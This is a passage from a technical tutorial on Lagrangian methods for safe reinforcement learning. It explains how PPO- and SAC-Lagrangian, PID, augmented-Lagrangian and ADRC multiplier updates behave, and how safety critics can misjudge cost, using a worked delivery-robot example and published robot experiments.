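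4. For each state in the batch, sample a new action from the current policy. Adjust the policy to increase Q(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a), plus SAC's bonus for varied actions.
5. Raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below. The cost can be the safety critic's average estimate on the batch or a measured cost.

The bonus for varied actions often has its own multiplier, which training adjusts to keep the policy's randomness above a chosen level. In that case, SAC-Lagrangian learns two multipliers at once.

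SAC-Lagrangian depends more on the safety critic than PPO-Lagrangian does. PPO-Lagrangian evaluates only actions that the agent has just taken, and its cost advantage includes the costs that followed them. SAC-Lagrangian uses its critics to evaluate newly sampled actions that may never have been tried, and moves the policy towards those with the best estimates. If Q_C underestimates the cost of an untried action, the policy drifts towards that action, just as it exploits errors in a cost model.

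### Why the critics are separate

RCPO's single critic has to relearn its estimates whenever λ changes. For the robot with two routes, a critic trained at λ = 10 values the shortcut at 8 and the detour at 5.8. If λ then rises to 30, the correct values are 4 and 5.4, but the policy keeps learning from the old values, and preferring the shortcut, until the critic has relearned them. Two critics store the shortcut's reward of 10 and risk of 0.20 separately, so the algorithm can immediately combine them with any λ.

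The theory avoids this problem by changing λ so slowly that the critic is always up to date. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that they use separate critics because they want λ to react quickly to violations. Their method adds terms to the λ update that respond to the current excess and to its rate of change. Separate critics require one extra network, but they also make it possible to check the safety critic on its own, which is hard when its estimate is mixed with the reward.

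### Dividing by 1 + λ

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the update roughly constant. It doesn't change which policy is best, or whether an action's penalised advantage is positive. Without the division, the action above would have an advantage of 0.5 at λ = 3 but −48 at λ = 100, and Stooke and colleagues warn that such large updates can destabilise learning. Dividing makes the advantage at λ = 100 about −0.48, and it can never go below −0.5, the negative of the action's cost advantage. They used the division in all their experiments, including those with the ordinary Lagrangian method. OmniSafe's *The Lagrange Algorithms* has the same formula.

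Dividing by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). A high multiplier therefore slows reward learning as well as discouraging harm. At λ = 100, the reward gets about 1 per cent of the weight, so an agent whose multiplier has risen sharply learns very little about its task until λ falls.

### Balancing the gradients

The right λ still depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward doubles, λ's initial value and step size must also double for training to proceed as before. The balance between reward and penalty can also shift during a run as the agent learns to earn more reward.

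Stooke and colleagues remove this dependence by multiplying the cost gradient by

β = (length of the reward gradient) / (length of the cost gradient).

The two gradients give the directions in which to change the policy's parameters to increase reward and cost. Scaling makes them the same length, so at λ = 1 reward and cost affect the policy update equally strongly. If every reward doubles, β also doubles, and λ doesn't need to change.

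They tested this scaling on a task from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, with the rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without the scaling, the three versions learned very differently because λ had to reach values about a factor of ten apart. With it, their cost, return and λ followed nearly the same curves.

Balancing changes what λ means, because the reward that the agent gives up per unit of cost is now λβ. In theory, λ should settle at 1 whenever the limit matters, since the reward gradient and λ times the scaled cost gradient must cancel at the best policy, and scaling has made the two gradients equally long. In practice, gradients are estimated from small, noisy samples, and the noise adds to their length, so the best λ can differ from 1. Spoor and colleagues used balancing in all their runs and searched for the best fixed λ on eight tasks with a limit of 25. It ranged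 from 0.73 to 4.33, even though returns ranged from about 4 on a button-pressing task to about 2,900 on HalfCheetah. So 1 is a sensible starting value, but the multiplier still needs to be adjusted from there.

The scaling can amplify noise when harm is rare. If a batch contains almost no cost, its cost gradient is small and mostly noise, and β scales it up to the size of the reward gradient. Spoor and colleagues use a running average of β, which dampens jumps in its value. Stooke and colleagues suggest that normalising rewards and costs might work as well, and OmniSafe has options to standardise each kind of advantage.

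### A limit in the wrong units

An easy mistake when updating λ from a critic is to compare the critic's discounted estimate with an undiscounted limit. Suppose the limit is 25 units of cost per episode of 1,000 steps. A policy exactly at the limit, with its cost spread evenly, incurs 0.025 per step. For this policy, a critic with γ = 0.99 gives a discounted estimate of about 0.025/(1 − 0.99) = 2.5. If the program compares 2.5 with 25, the policy appears to be far below the limit. λ then falls to 0 and stays there, and the agent trains as if there were no constraint. The estimate would reach 25 only if the policy incurred 250 units per episode, ten times the limit.

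This mistake produces no error message. The critic may be accurate, λ behaves as it should for a policy well within its limit, and the return looks excellent. Plotting the measured cost per episode next to the limit reveals the mistake.

One remedy is to compare the limit with the undiscounted cost of whole episodes instead of the critic's estimate. Stooke and colleagues update λ this way, which they can do because every episode has a fixed maximum length. The other remedy is to convert the limit into the critic's units. For episodes of T steps with evenly spread cost, this means multiplying the limit by (1 − γ^T) / (T(1 − γ)), which is 0.1 here.

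The conversion is unreliable if the cost is spread unevenly and the program uses only the critic's estimate from the start of the episode. The discounted total is about 16 if all 25 units come in the first 100 steps, but 0.002 if they come in the last 100. Averaging the critic's estimates over all the states in an episode helps, because each unit of cost then counts in the estimates for the hundred or so steps before it, whenever it occurs.

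Even with measured costs, PPO-Lagrangian still discounts the cost advantage, although λ responds to the full cost of an episode. With γ = 0.99, harm that occurs 300 steps after an action counts for about 5 per cent of its size. λ may then keep rising because of harm that the policy gets little training signal to avoid.

### Measured cost or the critic's estimate

Updating λ from measured costs, as in RCPO, keeps the critic's errors out of λ, but these costs are noisy when failures are rare. If the delivery robot fails in exactly 5 per cent of episodes, and λ changes after every 20 episodes, more than a third of the updates will follow a batch with no failures and about a quarter will follow a batch with two or more. λ therefore moves up and down even though the policy's failure rate is exactly on target. Unlike a consistent bias in the critic, these errors cancel over many updates, but the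 step size has to be small enough for λ to average over them.

An off-policy algorithm has a third source, the costs in its replay buffer, but these can be out of date. The agent's early failures stay in the buffer long after the agent has stopped making them, and they keep λ high when it should be falling. If the policy gets worse, the many older and safer steps delay the increase in λ. It is safer to store the total costs of the last few finished episodes separately and update λ from those, as PPO-Lagrangian does.

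Theile and colleagues compare the critic's estimate with a threshold instead. Their version of SAC-Lagrangian uses a cost discount of 0.9, a threshold of 0.05 and a step size of 0.01 for λ. They tested it on a path-planning task in which an aircraft-like agent, which can't stop or turn sharply, has to collect targets among obstacles. An episode ends at the first violation. Over three runs, the agent violated the constraints slightly less often than ordinary SAC but learned nothing about collecting targets.

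They don't give a cause beyond saying that the agent attended only to the constraint, but the settings suggest one. With these settings, any collision certain to happen within 28 steps puts the estimate above the threshold. Ordinary SAC ended every episode in a violation on this task. If the Lagrangian agent started out equally badly, λ would have risen at nearly every update until the reward hardly mattered. The update raises λ in the same way whether the current policy can't yet meet the limit or no policy can.

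### Initial value, step size and cap

According to OmniSafe, Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the initial value of λ and its step size. If these are too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, the agent may violate the constraint.

Libraries and papers use different initial values for the Lagrange multiplier. Stooke and colleagues use 0, Spoor and colleagues use 1.0, and the *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for SafePO, another open-source library, uses 0.001. The choice depends on whether harm during training matters. Starting near 0 lets the agent learn its task first, as in RCPO, while a higher value makes the early policies safer but may keep them from exploring.

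SafePO and the experiments by Spoor and colleagues both use a step size of 0.035, but its effect can differ between tasks because the plain dual ascent rule changes λ in proportion to the excess cost. If a robot incurs 60 units of cost against a limit of 25, λ rises by 0.035 × 35 ≈ 1.2 in one update. The delivery robot on the shortcut exceeds its limit by only 0.15 failures, so λ rises by about 0.005 per update and takes about 4,200 updates to reach 22.2.

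SafePO updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by the typical size of recent gradients. While the cost stays above the limit, λ therefore rises by about 0.035 per update whatever the excess, so the increase would be the same for both robots. Starting from 0.001, λ takes about 29 updates to reach 1, which is 580,000 steps if each update follows 20,000 steps of experience. Anyone who copies a step size from a paper therefore also needs to copy the optimiser and the units of the cost.

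A cap stops λ from growing indefinitely when no policy can meet the limit or the agent hasn't yet found one that does. Spoor and colleagues cap it at 100 in the version of PPO-Lagrangian with the extra terms. The cap has to be above λ*, or the algorithm can't enforce the limit. With a cap of 10 and no balancing, for example, the delivery robot would always take the shortcut. If λ stays at its cap for long, the designer should check whether the limit is feasible before raising the cap.

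Spoor and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe and also made a preliminary test of SAC with a penalty. Their settings are a reasonable starting point for similar simulated robots:

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per epoch | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 256 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.000005 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
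| λ | Learned, from 1.0 with step size 0.035 | Fixed at 15 values from 0.1 to 10 |
| Gradient balancing | Yes | Yes |

With these settings and a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian ended with an average cost between 19.9 and 27.8 on all eight tasks. These averages were close to the limit but exceeded it on four tasks. The SAC test covered one task, with five runs per value of λ, and PPO had the better trade-off between return and cost on that task. Since λ was fixed, the test doesn't show how well SAC would do with a learned multiplier. The policy's learning rate in SAC was 200 times lower than the critics', which is consistent with the theory's requirement that the critic learn faster than the policy.

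### A walking robot trained outside simulation

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, showed early on that SAC-Lagrangian can work on a real robot. They trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kilograms, from randomly initialised networks and without simulated data. While the robot moved, the computer sent about 50 commands per second to the motors and made two gradient updates per command.

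Their constraint kept the robot's body from tilting more than 15 degrees forwards or backwards, or 30 degrees sideways. At each step they computed a margin, the smaller of the two distances to these limits. A second critic learned the sum of future margins, and the policy maximised the reward critic plus λ times this one. (The sign is positive because a larger margin is safer.)

On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in about an hour and a half. In two of three runs it needed no help, and in the third a person had to free it from a corner twice. Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats with crevices, with 20 to 30 manual resets. An earlier project that trained the same kind of robot with SAC needed hundreds of interventions in a run.

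Most of that improvement probably came from other parts of the system. The robot learned several walking directions at once, and a scheduler always picked the one that led back to the middle of the training area. A hand-written controller stood the robot up after a fall, so a run without manual resets could still include many falls.

Ha and colleagues measured the effect of the multiplier only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times before it learned to walk, compared with more than 100 times with ordinary SAC. The best fixed penalty led to even fewer falls, but finding it meant training with several penalties, which would wear out a real robot. A fixed penalty 100 times larger stopped the robot from learning to walk well. The learned multiplier did nearly as well as the best fixed penalty without requiring a search over penalties.

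The demonstration was easier than the problem of an unknown cost in one respect, because Ha and colleagues could write down a formula for the margin. At every step, the robot received a measure of how close it was to tipping over. A robot that learned only from a failure flag would have had about 40 positive examples in all of training.

Their constraint is also looser than a limit on falls because it applies to the average margin. An upright robot has a margin of 15 degrees, so five upright steps offset one step pitched at 90 degrees. They updated λ using margins from the replay buffer, which depend on the robot's tilt when it collected the data, not on what the current policy would do. Data from the robot's first, clumsiest attempts therefore still affected λ after the robot had learned to walk.

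## Why cost and penalty oscillate, and how to damp them

λ lags behind the cost even when every measurement is fresh and exact, because dual ascent adds up past excesses over the limit. λ keeps rising until the cost has dropped below the limit. By then λ is often too high, and both λ and the cost swing back and forth. Old data in a replay buffer can add to the lag.

### One shortcut, five detours

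Suppose the robot with two routes starts at λ = 0 with a step size of 20, measures its failure rate exactly and always takes the route with the higher penalised score. It takes the shortcut while λ is below 22.22 and the detour when λ is above 22.22. Each update on the shortcut raises λ by 20 × 0.15 = 3, and each update on the detour lowers it by 20 × 0.03 = 0.6.

| Updates | Route | Failures per episode | λ at the start | λ at the end |
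|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Shortcut | 0.20 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 9–11 | Detour | 0.02 | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 12 | Shortcut | 0.20 | 22.2 | 25.2 |
| 13–17 | Detour | 0.02 | 25.2 | 22.2 |

Updates 12 to 17 then repeat forever, giving the same pattern of one shortcut and five detours as the earlier step size of 10. On average the robot meets the limit exactly, but the shortcut fails in 20 per cent of episodes and the detour is over-cautious.

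A smaller step size doesn't help. At a step size of 10, λ swings by 1.5 instead of 3, but the robot takes 15 updates to leave the shortcut for the first time. If each update follows 20 episodes, the robot fails about 60 times before then, while the limit would allow only 15 failures. At a step size of 20, it fails 32 times, and the limit would allow 8.

Lu and colleagues found similar behaviour in a problem with a single choice between two actions. An ordinary method that updates the policy and λ together kept oscillating, while their regularised method settled on a policy with the best reward and no violation.

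### How accumulated λ makes a policy over-cautious

A real policy can't switch routes immediately. Suppose the robot needs 20 more updates to switch after the other route starts to score higher. λ still passes 22.2 after 8 updates, but the robot keeps taking the shortcut, so λ reaches 84 before the robot switches. On the detour, λ falls by only 0.6 per update and needs 103 updates to get back to 22.2. The robot then needs another 20 to switch back, so it spends 123 updates on the detour even though its failure rate is within the limit throughout.

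After that, the robot alternates between 25 updates on the shortcut and 125 on the detour, and the average is still 0.05 failures. The detour phase is five times as long because the shortcut exceeds the limit by 0.15, while the detour is only 0.03 below it. λ falls more slowly when a cautious policy's cost is closer to the limit.

Control engineers call this build-up windup. Capping λ shortens the cautious phase but can let the robot exceed the limit, because violations no longer add to λ once it reaches the cap. With a cap of 30, the robot would alternate between 25 updates on the shortcut and 33 on the detour, and would fail in nearly 10 per cent of episodes.

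### A spring without friction

Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, explained the oscillation with an analogy from physics. Let x be the excess of cost over the limit, and suppose the agent earns more reward by raising x. In the simplest case, the objective to minimise is −x and the constraint is x = 0. If x' is the rate at which x changes during training, and λ' the rate at which λ changes, then

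x' = 1 − λ and λ' = αx,

where α is the step size for λ. The 1 is the pull of the reward, and λ is the pull of the penalty. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x'' + αx = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. If training starts at x = 0 and λ = 0, the solution is x = sin(√α t)/√α and λ = 1 − cos(√α t). The correct multiplier is 1, but λ swings between 0 and 2. It lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle, so the penalty is strongest just as the cost falls back to the limit, and it pushes the cost well below the limit. Quadrupling α halves both the peak excess and the length of a cycle, but the swings still never die out.

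Most problems have some damping. Platt and Barr show that it comes from the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. If the delivery robot takes the shortcut with probability p, its reward is 6 + 4p and its failure rate is 0.02 + 0.18p. Both are linear in p, so they have no curvature and provide no damping. Even if training changed p gradually, p would keep swinging around the correct value of one in six.

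Friction appears if λ also responds to the current excess. Let λ be the accumulated sum plus βx. Then λ' = αx + βx', and the equation becomes

x'' + βx' + αx = 0.

The critical value is β = 2√α, the smallest β at which x returns to zero without overshooting. At half this value, each peak is about 3 per cent as high as the previous one, and at a tenth of it, about half as high. Above the critical value, x returns more slowly.

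### The PID update

Stooke and colleagues built this idea into PPO. Their method has the three terms of a PID controller, a standard tool in industry: proportional, integral and derivative. After each batch of episodes, it updates λ as follows:

1. Compute the excess, Δ = J_C − d.
2. Add it to the running sum, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
3. Compute the rise in cost since an earlier measurement, D = max(0, J_C − earlier J_C).
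4. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is ordinary dual ascent. Only the integral term, K_I I, can hold λ at the right value once the cost equals the limit. With the proportional term alone and K_P = 1,000, λ would stay at 22.2 only if the delivery robot's cost remained 0.022 above the limit, so the robot would keep failing in 7.2 per cent of episodes.

The proportional term damps the oscillation. With K_P = 200, it adds 30 to λ while the robot takes the shortcut and subtracts 6 as soon as the robot takes the detour, so the penalty starts to fall before the accumulated sum does.

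The derivative term raises λ when cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit, but doesn't lower λ when cost is falling. In the spring model, this term slows the rise in cost and reduces the overshoot, but it can't stop the oscillation on its own.

The proportional term also reacts to noise in the latest measurement. If the robot measures its failure rate over 20 episodes, one extra failure raises the rate by 0.05. This changes λ by 10 through a proportional term with K_P = 200, but by only 1 through an integral term with K_I = 20. Stooke and colleagues therefore use a running average for the proportional term that keeps 95 per cent of its old value at each update. This brings back some of the delay, since the average reflects roughly the last 20 updates. For the derivative term, they compare the cost with its value 15 updates earlier.

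Damping λ doesn't help a robot that always takes the better-scoring route, because no value of λ makes it choose the shortcut one time in six. PID control works with policies that shift their probabilities gradually, as PPO's do.

### What the PID experiments showed

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, with robots from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Ordinary dual ascent caused oscillations or a slow-settling overshoot in most environments. When Doggo had to press buttons among hazards, a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200, and the return stayed high.

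Harm during training was measured by summing the excess over the cost limit across all updates. On four tasks, with four runs per setting, adding a proportional term reduced this total for every K_I below about 0.1. The term therefore gives a designer a wider range of workable K_I values.

Raising K_I made the swings in cost smaller and shorter, as in the spring model, and high values eliminated them, but it also lowered the reward. In the button task, raising K_I from 0.001 to 0.1 removed the visible swings in cost but made λ jump between extremes from one update to the next. Because the policy update divides by 1 + λ, the agent learns little about its task when λ is very high and little about safety when λ is near zero. Stooke and colleagues suggest that these jumps caused the loss of reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ was fairly steady, so the agent could improve its reward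 at every update.

Adding the derivative term removed the overshoot that remained in the button task. In two other tasks, the cost limit was raised partway through training, in one case from 10 to 35. With the derivative term, the cost rose towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less. A slow rise gives people monitoring a robot that learns while in use more time to intervene.

They chose the gains by hand and presented this as evidence that the method is easy to tune. Developers promoting two later methods disagree, saying PID control is too sensitive to its gains. Their results at least show that PID control doesn't always help. One group found it worse than ordinary dual ascent on four navigation tasks, while the other found fewer violations with it in seven of eight comparisons. Spoor and colleagues, who have no method of their own to promote, also compared the two updates.

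### Adding a squared penalty

Platt and Barr damped the oscillation by adding (c/2)x² to the objective. In the spring model, this pulls x towards zero with a force of cx, and the equation becomes x'' + cx' + αx = 0. The squared penalty therefore has the same effect as a proportional term with β = c, though the two can differ when the constraint is curved. They tested it on a decoding problem with a linear objective, where the basic method oscillated without damping. Setting c to 0.2 stopped the oscillation in both a small and a larger version of the problem, and any value from 0.02 to 2 worked.

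A Lagrangian with a squared penalty is known as an augmented Lagrangian. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine one with PPO. Their method, APPO, replaces the weight λ in the policy update with

max(0, λ + σ × excess),

where σ sets the strength of the squared penalty and the excess is an estimate for the policy that PPO is currently updating. The penalty therefore weakens during the update itself as the cost falls. If λ is above zero, it also acts before the policy reaches the limit. With λ = 10 and σ = 100, it starts when the cost is 0.1 below the limit.

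With the multiplier alone, all mixtures of the delivery robot's two routes tie at λ = 22.2. With the squared penalty added, the single best policy is to take the shortcut one time in six. The penalty also reduces the effect of an error in λ, because the excess over the limit near the solution is about (λ* − λ)/σ. If λ is 20 instead of 22.2, the robot fails in 7.2 per cent of episodes with σ = 100 and in 5.2 per cent with σ = 1,000.

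Dai and colleagues prove that a finite σ is enough for the augmented problem to have the same best feasible policies as the original one. The required value isn't known in advance, so APPO multiplies σ by a constant factor whenever violations exceed 1/σ. It never lowers σ, so a few bad batches early in training can leave the penalty permanently stiffer.

They compared APPO with other methods on eight tasks. These are the results for the four navigation tasks, each with a limit of 25. Each cell gives return, then cost:

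| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | APPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 16.2 / 22.2 | 11.3 / 24.8 | 23.6 / 24.3 |
| Car Goal | 28.1 / 20.2 | 15.5 / 24.2 | 28.1 / 18.5 |
| Point Button | 6.6 / 17.8 | 2.3 / 20.1 | 8.6 / 20.4 |
| Car Button | 1.8 / 23.9 | 1.0 / 20.7 | 2.2 / 23.9 |

APPO's advantage over the ordinary multiplier is clear only on Point Goal. On Car Button, its return is 2.2 ± 2.4 and its cost is 23.9 ± 52.3 (95 per cent intervals), so the average cost is weak evidence of whether APPO reliably meets the limit.

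The evidence on oscillation is stronger. When a simulated four-legged robot had to run under a speed limit, the ordinary multiplier lagged visibly behind the cost, and the penalty was first too weak and then too strong. The robot's final average cost was 80.9, below the limit of 103.1, and its reward was 6 per cent lower than with APPO, which kept the cost just under the limit. PID control reduced the oscillation, and APPO reduced it further.

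### The squared penalty in a diffusion policy

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies a squared penalty to a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action over several steps. Such a policy can represent two separate good actions, such as passing a wall on the left or on the right, which a single bell curve can't. But the Lagrangian guides every refinement step, so a swing in λ disturbs how the policy generates actions.

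With the ordinary Lagrangian, λ was unstable and the policy repeatedly broke the cost limit. Training was steadier with the squared penalty, and the policy met the limit on every task tested. However, adding a squared penalty to ordinary SAC did not consistently improve results. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to SAC's Gaussian policy, which they say is unsuited to such an irregular objective.

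Their penalty also differs from APPO's because it squares the excess cost predicted for each action, while APPO squares the excess of the policy's average cost. At λ = 22.2, with a penalty strength of 100, their formula adds 1.125 to the shortcut's penalty but only 0.045 to the detour's, so the two routes no longer tie and the robot prefers the detour. According to their theorem, the squared penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, but this example suggests that it can make a policy over-cautious if the actions' predicted costs differ from the limit.

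### Giving the cost a moving target

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the PID update in two ways, using another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC).

The first is a temporary target for the cost. It starts at the current cost and moves smoothly down to the limit, at a speed set by a parameter c_r. If the cost starts at 60 and is steady, the limit is 25 and c_r is 0.1 per update, the target is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50. The controller compares the cost with this target, so λ doesn't rise sharply at the start of training. But the target also allows early violations, which are acceptable only where failures are harmless.

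The second change is an observer, a running estimate of everything other than λ that moves the cost, such as noise and the agent's growing skill. The controller adjusts λ to cancel this disturbance. Once the target has settled at the limit, the update with a fixed observer gain is the same as a PID update, so the observer amounts to a rule for choosing the three PID gains together. Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum observer gain and estimate it from changes in the measured cost. This estimate divides by the change in cost between updates, so it can become very large when the cost barely moves.

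They measured how often the cost exceeded the limit during training, with four algorithms. TRPO is an on-policy predecessor of PPO, while DDPG and TD3 are off-policy actor-critic methods. Each cell gives the percentage of violations with an ordinary multiplier, PID and ADRC:

| Algorithm | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
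| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

ADRC had the fewest violations throughout, but on RacecarGoal its advantage with the two off-policy algorithms is too small to mean much. In a separate test with PPO on that task, removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent and removing the observer's adjustment raised it to 54 per cent, so both components contribute to the improvement.

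Zhang and colleagues' results show that their method still benefits from trial-and-error tuning, which they say it makes unnecessary. On RacecarGoal with PPO, the violation rate was 20 per cent when one of the gains was 0.01, 33 per cent when it was 0.1 and 70 per cent when it was 1. All three rates are lower than the 79 per cent they report for PID in this comparison.

### Methods whose final policy converges

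The goal of the theoretical work mentioned earlier is to make the last policy safe, without storing and mixing earlier ones. Regularised methods damp the oscillation by adding curvature to the problem. For example, a bonus for randomness in the policy adds curvature because it is a curved function of the robot's probability of taking the shortcut.

Lu and colleagues also shrink λ slightly at every update, by a fraction proportional to a parameter μ. This damps the oscillation, but the shrinkage has to be small because it takes a permanent positive excess to offset it. That excess is about μλ*. For the delivery robot, even μ = 0.001 gives an excess of 0.022, or a failure rate of 7.2 per cent.

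After training, Lu and colleagues' algorithm keeps λ fixed and trains a policy for it once more, so the policy can catch up with λ. Unlike many earlier guarantees, theirs doesn't assume that an episode can start in any state. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) had already proved that the last policy converges for any number of constraints, assuming exact value functions. By Lu and colleagues' comparison, halving the permitted error could take about 1,000 times as much work with that method and about 11 times as much with theirs.

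Optimistic methods anticipate the next gradient, commonly by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For λ, each update then adds the current excess plus its change since the last update. Over many updates, these changes add up to the current excess, so λ has an integral term and a proportional term of equal strength. Optimism therefore damps oscillations much as PI control does, although optimistic methods also apply this correction to the policy.

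*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* proves that the error of its optimistic method shrinks by a constant factor with each update. Lu and colleagues point out that this rate depends on constants that may be unbounded. *ReLOAD* (2023) proves convergence for a broader family of optimistic methods. In its experiments, training a policy with the multiplier fixed at its optimal value performed worse than ReLOAD, which fits the delivery robot's problem of tied routes.

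All these remedies keep a single λ for each constraint, unlike multiplier networks, which output a different λ for each state. They differ in what the designer has to tune and in who has tested them:

| Remedy | Main settings it adds | Evidence for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| PID | K_P, K_D, two smoothing factors and a delay | Its own authors, rivals and Spoor and colleagues |
| APPO | Initial σ and its growth factor | Its own authors |
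| ADRC | Target speed and two gains; the observer gain comes from data | Its own authors |
| Augmented Lagrangian with diffusion | Penalty strength, temperature, number of cost critics and samples | Its own authors |
| Regularised methods | Randomness bonus, leak and policy steps per update | Proofs and tests by their own authors |
| Optimistic methods | None beyond the step sizes | Proofs and tests by their own authors |

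PID control is the sensible first choice because it needs only a few extra lines of code and people other than its inventors have tested it. APPO is worth trying if noise in the measured cost makes a proportional term hard to use.

### Reading the training curves

The designer should plot cost and λ separately for each run, with the limit marked. Runs rarely oscillate in step, so their average can look smooth and stay close to the limit while every run swings far above and below it.

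If λ lags the cost by a quarter cycle, peaking as the cost falls through the limit and bottoming out as it rises through it, there is too little damping. The spring model gives a starting value for the proportional term. If a full cycle takes T updates, critical damping needs K_P ≈ K_I × T/π, however strongly the policy responds to λ. With K_I = 0.01 and a cycle of 60 updates, K_P should be about 0.19. Noise may make a lower value necessary, and smoothing over a large part of the cycle would weaken the damping.

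If λ keeps rising while the cost stays flat above the limit, the limit may be impossible to meet. Platt and Barr give the example of requiring both x = 0 and x = 1, where their method settles on a compromise but the multipliers grow forever. The designer can check for this by training a policy to minimise cost alone. If that policy's cost is also above the limit, a higher λ is unlikely to help. If the policy meets the limit, the problem is in the training. Waiting for λ to rise further is pointless in either case. When the policy update divides by 1 + λ, increasing λ from 100 to 200 raises the cost's share of the weight only from 99.0 to 99.5 per cent, but λ then takes much longer to come down.

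A λ that stays at zero is harmless if the measured cost is below the limit, because the agent can maximize reward without exceeding it. An ordinary multiplier should rise when the cost is above the limit, so if it stays at zero, that is probably because the limit is in the wrong units or the critic underestimates the cost. Augmented methods are an exception, since their squared penalty applies above the limit even when λ is zero. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the policy came within the limit and λ settled at zero.

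## When the critic misses danger or sees too much of it

Damping the multiplier doesn't help if the safety critic is wrong, because λ then settles at the wrong value. Suppose the robot with two routes updates λ from its critic's estimates, and training settles on the mix of routes whose estimated failure rate is 0.05. The true risks are always 0.20 for the shortcut and 0.02 for the detour:

| Estimated risk, shortcut / detour | Trips on the shortcut | True failures per episode | Reward |
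|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 / 0.02 (correct) | 17% | 0.050 | 6.67 |
| 0.15 / 0.02 | 23% | 0.062 | 6.92 |
| 0.22 / 0.04 | 6% | 0.030 | 6.22 |
| 0.20 / 0.06 | 0% | 0.020 | 6.00 |

The underestimate in the second row leads the robot to break the limit. The violation is hard to notice because the estimated cost is exactly at the limit, and the reward is higher than it should be. In the third row, the critic overestimates both risks by 0.02, and the robot gives up 0.45 of its reward to be safer than the limit requires.

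In the last row, even the detour appears to break the limit, so λ grows without bound, by 0.2 per update with a step size of 20. After 1,000 updates it has risen by 200. If the critic is corrected then, λ takes more than 300 further updates to lose that gain.

Errors in the reward critic usually do less harm than errors in the cost critic. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. But the algorithm compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so even a small error in that estimate can push λ in the wrong direction.

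### What measured cost can correct

If the robot updates λ from its measured failures instead, it ends up with the right mix of routes in all three cases. In the second row, the critic estimates the difference between the two risks as 0.13 rather than 0.18, so the routes tie at λ = 30.8 rather than 22.2. The measured failures keep raising λ until it reaches 30.8. In the third row, the critic's estimate of the difference is correct, so the routes still tie at λ = 22.2.

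But λ multiplies all the critic's estimates by the same number, so it can't correct their order. Suppose the critic puts the shortcut's risk at 0.02, the same as the detour's. The shortcut then scores 4 points more than the detour at every λ. The robot keeps taking the shortcut and failing on one trip in five, while λ keeps rising. Adjusting λ from measured cost therefore compensates for a critic that misjudges the overall level of risk, but the critic must still rank the actions correctly by risk.

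### Why critics underestimate danger

One cause is a lack of failures to learn from. Ten trips on the shortcut produce at most one failure 38 per cent of the time, and a critic that matches this record puts the risk at 0.10 or lower. Chance can also make the critic overestimate risk. Fifty trips on the detour produce three or more failures about 8 per cent of the time, which leads to an estimate of 0.06 or higher.

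The critic has to extrapolate from similar actions to predict the cost of actions the agent has never tried. If nearly all the actions in its data were harmless, it will tend to predict that new ones are harmless too. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) found in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that critics underestimated cost early in training on navigation tasks where collisions were rare. The agents exceeded the cost limit during this period, both in training and in tests.

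The policy makes this worse by favoring actions with low risk estimates. Suppose ten actions all have a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.054 on average. The policy prefers the action with that estimate, although it's no safer than the others. Wu and colleagues point out that the error then spreads, because the critic uses its estimate for the chosen action as part of the target for the previous step.

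They measured this bias in SAC-Lagrangian by running the current policy for 100 episodes at intervals and comparing its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy exceeded the cost limit. Cheng and colleagues add that λ usually starts small, so when the early estimates are wrong, the penalty may be too weak to move the policy away from actions with high reward and high cost.

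### Why over-caution lasts

Critics have the same asymmetry that Chirra and colleagues described in cost models. When a critic underestimates a risk, the resulting failures correct the estimate, but when it overestimates one, the agent stays away and never gets the experience that would correct it.

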